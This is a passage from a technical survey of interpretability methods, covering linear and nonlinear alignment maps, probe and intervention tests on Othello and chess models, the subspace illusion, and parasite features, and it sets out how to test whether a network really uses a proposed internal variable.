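The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. Even with a nonlinear map, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% on the trained equality network. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but got no higher than 55% on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues suspect that it was too small to represent the complicated function required. The trained network had moved inputs with the same equalities closer together. In the first layer, the closest such pairs were about 20 times closer than the closest pairs with different equalities. A map of limited size can therefore still distinguish some candidate algorithms, but the result depends on the map's size as well as the network.

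### Linear maps, new inputs and untrained copies

One obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, IIA for linear maps rose roughly as the network learned the task, while IIA for an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis here, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to expect a linear encoding. Allowing only linear maps needn't exclude digits arranged on a circle, because a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation with k = 2 can swap that plane.

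Some linear maps are more flexible than others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix, not just rotations, so the direction that reads a variable can differ from the direction that changes it. In the multiplication example, this lets the algorithm b(s − b) fit perfectly, because the matrix can read a + b from the source and then change a while leaving b alone. A comparison of targets should therefore use the same kind of map for every candidate. Even linear maps can find spurious variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for invertible linear maps and, under stricter assumptions, for rotations.

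Testing on new inputs rules out many lookup tables, provided that the inputs are new in the relevant way. For the task with names, that means splitting the data by name, not just by sentence. In the main experiment on this task, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also still did reasonably well.

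Wu and colleagues had already made similar checks with Alpaca. They trained an alignment for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On the random network, IIA fell to 0 in all these checks and when they applied the alignment to another random network.

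The third safeguard is to repeat each run on an untrained copy of the network. Every candidate target needs this control, because a variable that depends on only a few input features may be easier to construct from random activations than one that depends on many. As with probes, the search must be as flexible on the untrained network as on the trained one. If a candidate scores higher than the others by the same margin in both networks, that margin is not evidence of what the network learned.

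### When blocks keep their meaning

Two runs for the same candidate may return different coordinates, and it isn't obvious whether the runs disagree. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study this question using identifiability theory, which concerns how precisely data can determine a representation. Often the data determine only which block of coordinates belongs to a concept, not the coordinates within it.

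Suppose that each variable of an algorithm has its own block of coordinates, and that setting a block has the same effect as setting its variable. Zaghw and colleagues prove that two kinds of change always preserve this correspondence: invertible changes within a block, and reorderings of the coordinates, as long as the record of which coordinates form each block is updated to match. Any change that can't be built from these two kinds breaks the correspondence for at least one algorithm, but may preserve it for others.

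Their example of a change that breaks it has the same form as the choice of target in Othello. It replaces two binary variables x₁ and x₂ with x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂, where ⊕ is exclusive or. If x₁ is the colour of a disc and x₂ is whose turn it is, the new first variable is mine/yours. In the original variables, "set the colour to black" changes x₁ regardless of x₂. In the new variables, it becomes "make the disc mine if black is to move and yours if white is", which depends on the turn. The two descriptions contain the same information, but different changes count as simple replacements in each, and interchange interventions can detect this difference.

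For DAS, the subspace is therefore what to report and compare, rather than its individual axes. Two runs agree if they find the same subspaces, even if the axes inside them differ. But if one run's subspace mixes two of the other's, the runs may support different variables even when both have a high IIA.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea by training eleven autoencoders on artificial data with two known concepts. One served as the reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. The researchers edited a block in the reference to change a concept, then transferred the edit to those four with a linear map and a shift for each block. The edited outputs differed from the correct ones by 0.9–1.2% of the variance, compared with 0.7% in the reference. The architecture matched the way they generated the data, and they used labelled examples to identify which block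 held which concept. The theorem likewise assumes that the blocks and their correspondence to an algorithm are known, so it can't supply the candidate variables.

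## Testing the chosen target on new conditions and by intervention

A search over probe labels or with DAS ends with one chosen target. So far, the evidence for that target comes from one network, one kind of input and the variables the search covered. Further tests change these one at a time.

| Test | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | The games or sentences, but not their kind | The target won by luck, or data leaked between the sets |
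| Shifted inputs | The kind of input, such as late positions instead of early ones | The target stands in for something that accompanies it only on the original inputs |
| Other variables | The variable to be defined, such as another square of the board | The rule of definition fits only the cases that suggested it |
| Other trained networks | The weights, and perhaps the training data or the game | The encoding is peculiar to one network, or the new network can't do the task |
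| Interventions | The activation itself | The network doesn't use what the probe reads, or the edit was too small or in the wrong place |

The tests are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest, because a target can pass an intervention test on familiar inputs and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

When testing a probe on shifted inputs, the researcher has to decide whether to freeze its weights or only the target's definition. If a probe with frozen weights fails but a refitted one succeeds, the target is still linearly readable, but along a different direction. If both fail, the target is no longer linearly readable. Levy and Geva froze both the weights and the definition when they applied their digit probes to number words. A new network always needs new probe weights, because its coordinates have no fixed relation to those of the old one, so the researcher can freeze only the target's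 definition.

### Held-out parameterizations

Fresh games test a rule of definition only on the squares that the researcher used to choose it. To test the rule itself, the researcher can keep some squares out of the search. For Othello, the design could be:

1. Split the games into training, selection and test sets, as in any search.
2. Split the squares too. Rotations and reflections sort the 64 squares into ten classes, such as the four corners. Assign half of each class to the search and hold out the other half, which gives 32 squares each.
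3. On the search squares, score all seven products of p, f and t (who placed the disc, whether it has flipped an even number of times, and whose turn it is). Choose one rule for all 32 squares.
4. Write down which rule should win on the held-out squares, by what margin, and which rivals should fail.
5. Train new probes for all seven targets on the held-out squares, and score them on the test games.

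The classes matter because no player can flip a disc in a corner, so for corners "mine" and "placed by the player to move" are the same target. If all the corners ended up in one half, the two halves would not be equally hard.

If the search produces the rule "mine or yours, except on edge squares, where black or white works better", the held-out edge squares test that exception. A definition chosen separately for each square makes no prediction about the held-out squares, so the design excludes it before anyone trains a probe.

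The 32 held-out squares share the same games and activations, so they are not 32 independent confirmations. A shortcut that works on every square would also pass, so it is worth testing a consequence of the rule that the search did not use.

One such consequence can be tested with a probe trained only on black's turns. On those turns "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the training can't favour either definition. On white's turns, a black disc belongs to the opponent. If the network records colour, the probe will still identify the discs' colours correctly on those turns. If it records discs relative to the player to move, the probe's answers will be correct only after the researcher swaps "black" and "white".

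### Planned tests and later discoveries

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that the probe for black's turns transferred fairly well to white's turns once the labels were swapped, though less well in the corners. The directions of the two players' probes were nearly exact opposites. The evaluation used 100 games and left out the first and last few moves. Nanda had trained the probe on layer 6, and it also worked in layer 4 without retraining, but less well in layers 3 and 7.

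Nanda was exploring and had not set a pass mark in advance, but the order of events still resembles the split-square design. The idea came largely from one neuron that responded to white on D1 with black on E2 at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. Nanda then trained probes for the whole board, which tested the pattern from those two squares on the rest of the board.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted before the result that the earlier nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Olah's prediction supports looking for a better target, but it didn't specify the mine/yours target.

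Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect which discs had changed colour on the latest move. Few discs change on a given move, so they scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of flagged discs that had flipped with the share of flipped discs that were flagged. F1 rose from 0.75 in the first layer to 0.97 in the sixth. Andrew Lee discovered this encoding after the relative labels had already succeeded, and Nanda and colleagues call it unexpected, so it wasn't a planned test of those labels. The result also doesn't help us choose between the two frames, because "flipped" means the same thing in both.

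In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) moved the test from Othello to chess, training networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. Karvonen fixed the target in advance by adopting the relative labels from the Othello work. Linear probes classified each square into 13 categories (empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either side). On 10,000 unseen games, the best probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights.

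Karvonen trained one set of probes on white's turns and another on black's. Within each set, "my pawn" and "white pawn" are the same label or a simple swap, so the 99.6% accuracy doesn't favor either the relative or the absolute frame. It shows only that the board can be read linearly on each side's turns.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) later made the stronger claim, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, that linear probes on chess networks succeeded only when pieces were labeled mine/yours rather than white/black. They cite Karvonen's paper for this, but it contains no such comparison, so the claim has no numbers to support it. Their own scores can't settle the question because they use only positions with white to move.

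Their better evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretable features typically described the board from the point of view of the player to move, as in "my king is pinned". One feature responded to an opposing knight on e7 when white was to move and on e2 when black was, both one square from the opponent's back rank.

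That feature reverses the board as well as the colours, which suggests a new target that counts ranks from the mover's side. The rules of chess give a reason to expect this, since the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions and exchanging the players therefore also means turning the board around. In Othello, exchanging the colours is enough. A single probe for both sides' turns in chess should therefore do better with the new target. Karvonen and colleagues matched the feature to its meaning by eye, so this is still a hypothesis to test on new games.

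A failure on another network is harder to interpret than a success. Hazineh and colleagues replicated the mine/yours result on their own Othello network, but Karvonen notes that the same techniques had given poor results on an Othello network trained on games between people. Karvonen suspected that the 132,921 games in its training data were too few, and used about 120 times as many for chess. If the Othello network never learned to track the board, its results can't be used to decide which definition of the board is right.

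### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Nanda and colleagues planned their main interventions as a test of whether the network uses the relative labels. They took over the design and scoring from Li and colleagues' earlier work, so neither could have been adapted to the new target. Each of the 1,000 cases consists of a partial game and an edited board that differs from the real one. To make a disc "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer:

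new activation = x + α·(probe direction).

If the edited board has N legal moves, they compared the network's N highest-ranked moves with the legal moves and counted both wrong and missing ones. Erasing a disc works the same way, but uses the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors per board.

| Edit | No intervention | Nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
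| Change whose disc it is | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.686 | – | 0.486 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.988 | – | 0.112 |

Both lists have N moves, so every wrong move comes with a missing one. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at most one edited board in twenty had any mistake.

The edits in the nonlinear column work almost as well, and they use gradient descent to adjust the activation until a nonlinear probe for black/white/empty predicts the new board. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to show that the relative labels are the right ones, since a flexible editing method can find the useful direction without them. The better argument for mine/yours is that a fixed direction for each square and label is enough, even though adding the "mine" direction has to make a disc black on black's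 turns and white on white's.

The edit that undoes a flip fits the same account. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who has just moved, so undoing the flip always gives it back to the player to move. One direction can do this in the relative frame, but in the absolute frame the colour change would reverse every turn. The edit removed about 70% of the errors, so it is weaker evidence for the account than the other edits.

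The end-game test followed an unexpected finding that, from about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the right board. This suggested that it might use a simpler rule when few squares were left. The edits still worked in the end game, which suggests that the network uses the board as well.

These results are much stronger than Nanda's first attempts, a few case studies with a scale factor adjusted between 0 and 16, which Nanda called the weakest part of the project. The later experiments also showed that the edits work only if they cover enough layers. Later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may partly undo the edit.

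### Separating two readable targets

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for mine/yours and another for black/white, and linear probes can decode both perfectly. If the later layers use only the mine/yours coordinate to predict legal moves, reversing it changes the predictions, while reversing the black/white coordinate has no effect. Probe scores depend on what the earlier layers encoded, but the effect of an edit also depends on what the later layers use.

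As with interchange interventions, the candidates have to predict different outputs. A researcher could learn the "black" direction on black's turns and add it on white's turns. The disc should then become white if the network uses relative labels and black if it uses colour. The researcher could tell which happened by counting the network's errors against the legal moves for the board with a white disc and for the board with a black one.

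For each of 5,000 chess positions, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square to delete the piece from the network's board representation, and sampled five moves. In the 16-layer network, the share of moves that were legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The starting rate was low by design, because the unedited network often moved the missing piece. Any edit that changed the network's choice of move might therefore have raised the rate a little. Subtracting an equally long vector for an unrelated square would measure this effect.

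The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the board that the probes decode. When Karvonen instead searched in each position for a scale that produced legal moves, the success rate reached about 98%. Karvonen rightly presents this rate as an upper bound, because choosing the scale by its result is another search.

### The subspace illusion

An edit can produce the predicted output even when the network doesn't normally use the edited direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen when a researcher swaps part of an activation between two inputs.

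Take an activation with two coordinates, (a, b). For one class of input a is +1 and for the other −1, but the later layers ignore it. The coordinate b is 0 on all ordinary inputs, though the output would change if it were anything else. The network gets its answer by another route. Now swap only the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 between the base (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0):

(−1, 0) + [v·(2, 0)]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

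The swap has changed b from 0 to 1, so the output changes, as if the diagonal held the class. Swapping the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. A larger effect from a partial swap than from the complete one is a reason to suspect an illusion. Makelov and colleagues show that subspaces with more dimensions can have the same problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

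Part of the dispute is whether a faithful edit may change something that later layers ignore. Suppose instead that the earlier layers write the two classes as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the later layers still read only b. Swapping the diagonal now transfers exactly what the network wrote, although half of the change is in the ignored coordinate. Wu and colleagues are right that changing an ignored coordinate is not by itself a reason to reject an explanation. The two examples differ in whether b varies with the class on ordinary inputs, which a researcher can measure.

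### Parasite features

Even if both directions vary on ordinary inputs, the link between them can be spurious. Sutter and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, combine a discriminating direction d, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction s, which changes the output when the activation moves along it. The network need not connect the two. If they are at right angles, an invertible linear map can turn an interchange intervention into

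new activation = x_b + [d·(x_s − x_b)](d + λs),

where x_b and x_s are the base and source activations. The map reads the property along d and writes the result along s, multiplied by λ. When the two inputs differ in the property, the activation moves far along s and the output changes. When they don't, it hardly moves.

The same λ has to work both when the classes differ and when they match. Suppose that the activation's coordinate along d is between 0.9 and 1.1 for one class and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other. Its coordinate along s has absolute value between 1.5 and 2, and the output is settled beyond ±1. When the classes differ, λ must exceed (2 + 1)/1.8, or about 1.67, to move every activation into the settled range on the other side. When they match, λ must stay below 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to keep the output unchanged, so any value between these bounds works. A rotation has to read and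 write along the same direction and can't amplify, so it needs a much larger gap between the classes.

To show that this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular after a man and plural after a woman, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". They used an ordinary rotation, and also a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1b, the rotation with the added transformation strongly controlled the verb on held-out sentences.

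The experiment was repeated on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the extended map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for the rotation used in ordinary DAS. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 for the extended map and 13 for the rotation, so ordinary DAS found the false link just as easily.

Testing on new words doesn't expose a parasite feature, because both of its directions generalise. In another experiment, the map made a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives not used in training, the map multiplied the odds of the intended sentiment by about 37. This result rules out a lookup table, which would have failed on these words, but not a parasite feature.

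### The carry in two-digit addition

Gender is an implausible control on verb number, but a carry variable in addition is plausible. A published benchmark for interpretability methods includes an algorithm that adds the units, adds the tens, and records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

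Rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. The extended map succeeded, most clearly in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then kept the carry as the property but required the swap to add or subtract a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The swap worked in at least 96.6% of cases for every number. Correct addition never involves adding 7 for a carry, so success with 10 isn't evidence that the network adds 10 because of the carry.

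They also removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activation and ran the rest of the network. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials that removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy was 99.12% ± 0.13. If the units digits are evenly distributed, 45% of sums need a carry, so a network that always assumed there was no carry would be right only about 55% of the time. The network evidently did not need this subspace to add, even though intervening on it was enough to change the answer.

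This doesn't quite prove that the network doesn't use the subspace. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later components can compensate for a removed one. The network might also hold a second copy of the carry, or have nearly finished computing the sum by layer 20. The result also doesn't show that the network has no carry variable, since the network could encode one nonlinearly.

### The landscape test

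A third check maps the space around the activations. Sutter and colleagues laid a regular grid over the two coordinates from the extended map. At each grid point, they set the two coordinates of a random test prompt to that point and recorded how the output changed.

For both suspected parasites, the ordinary prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. The prompts were separated by class along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changed the output. The comparison case was real subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are". In that case, the singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, and a single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the output.

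The test shows only two coordinates at a time, and the comparison rests on one faithful feature. Right angles are a warning sign of a parasite feature, but one can exist without them. The definition of a parasite feature also depends on the two directions being "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues don't define exactly. They offer two conditions, either of which they think should generally be enough: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect what the other does.

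The carry allows a stricter test, because the sum of two units digits can carry at most one. If a prompt already has a carry, pushing its activation further in the "carry" direction should not change the answer, whereas a direction that only steers the answer would add another ten. The push would have to be small enough to keep the activation within its usual range.

The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem because the probes, unlike DAS, learned their directions from board labels alone. A probe direction could still happen to steer something unrelated, as Sutter and colleagues warn, but that seems very unlikely to happen on many squares and still produce the right legal moves. It would also be useful to remove the directions and check whether the model makes the predicted mistakes.

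### What each pattern of results supports

The table applies when the researcher has fixed the target and the pass mark before each test. An "arbitrary pairing" is a control such as adding 7 for a carry.

| Fresh samples | New inputs, variables or networks | Intervention | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Pass | Fails on new inputs, even with refitted weights | Not yet run | The target is linearly readable on the original kind of input |
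| Pass | Passes on new inputs only with refitted weights | Not yet run | The target is readable on both kinds of input, along different directions |
| Pass | Fails on held-out squares | Not yet run | The rule describes the squares used to choose it |
| Pass | Fails in another network that can do the task | Not yet run | The encoding belongs to the first network, not to the task in general |
| Pass | Pass | No effect | The target is readable, with no evidence that the network uses it there |
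| Pass | Pass | Works, but so do arbitrary pairings | The researcher can steer the output, with no evidence for the proposed variable |
| Pass | Pass | Works, and arbitrary pairings fail, but removal does little harm | The variable can affect the output, but the network may have a copy or not need it |
| Pass | Pass | Works, arbitrary pairings fail, and removal causes the predicted errors | The network uses this variable, or one that predicts the same result for every edit tried |
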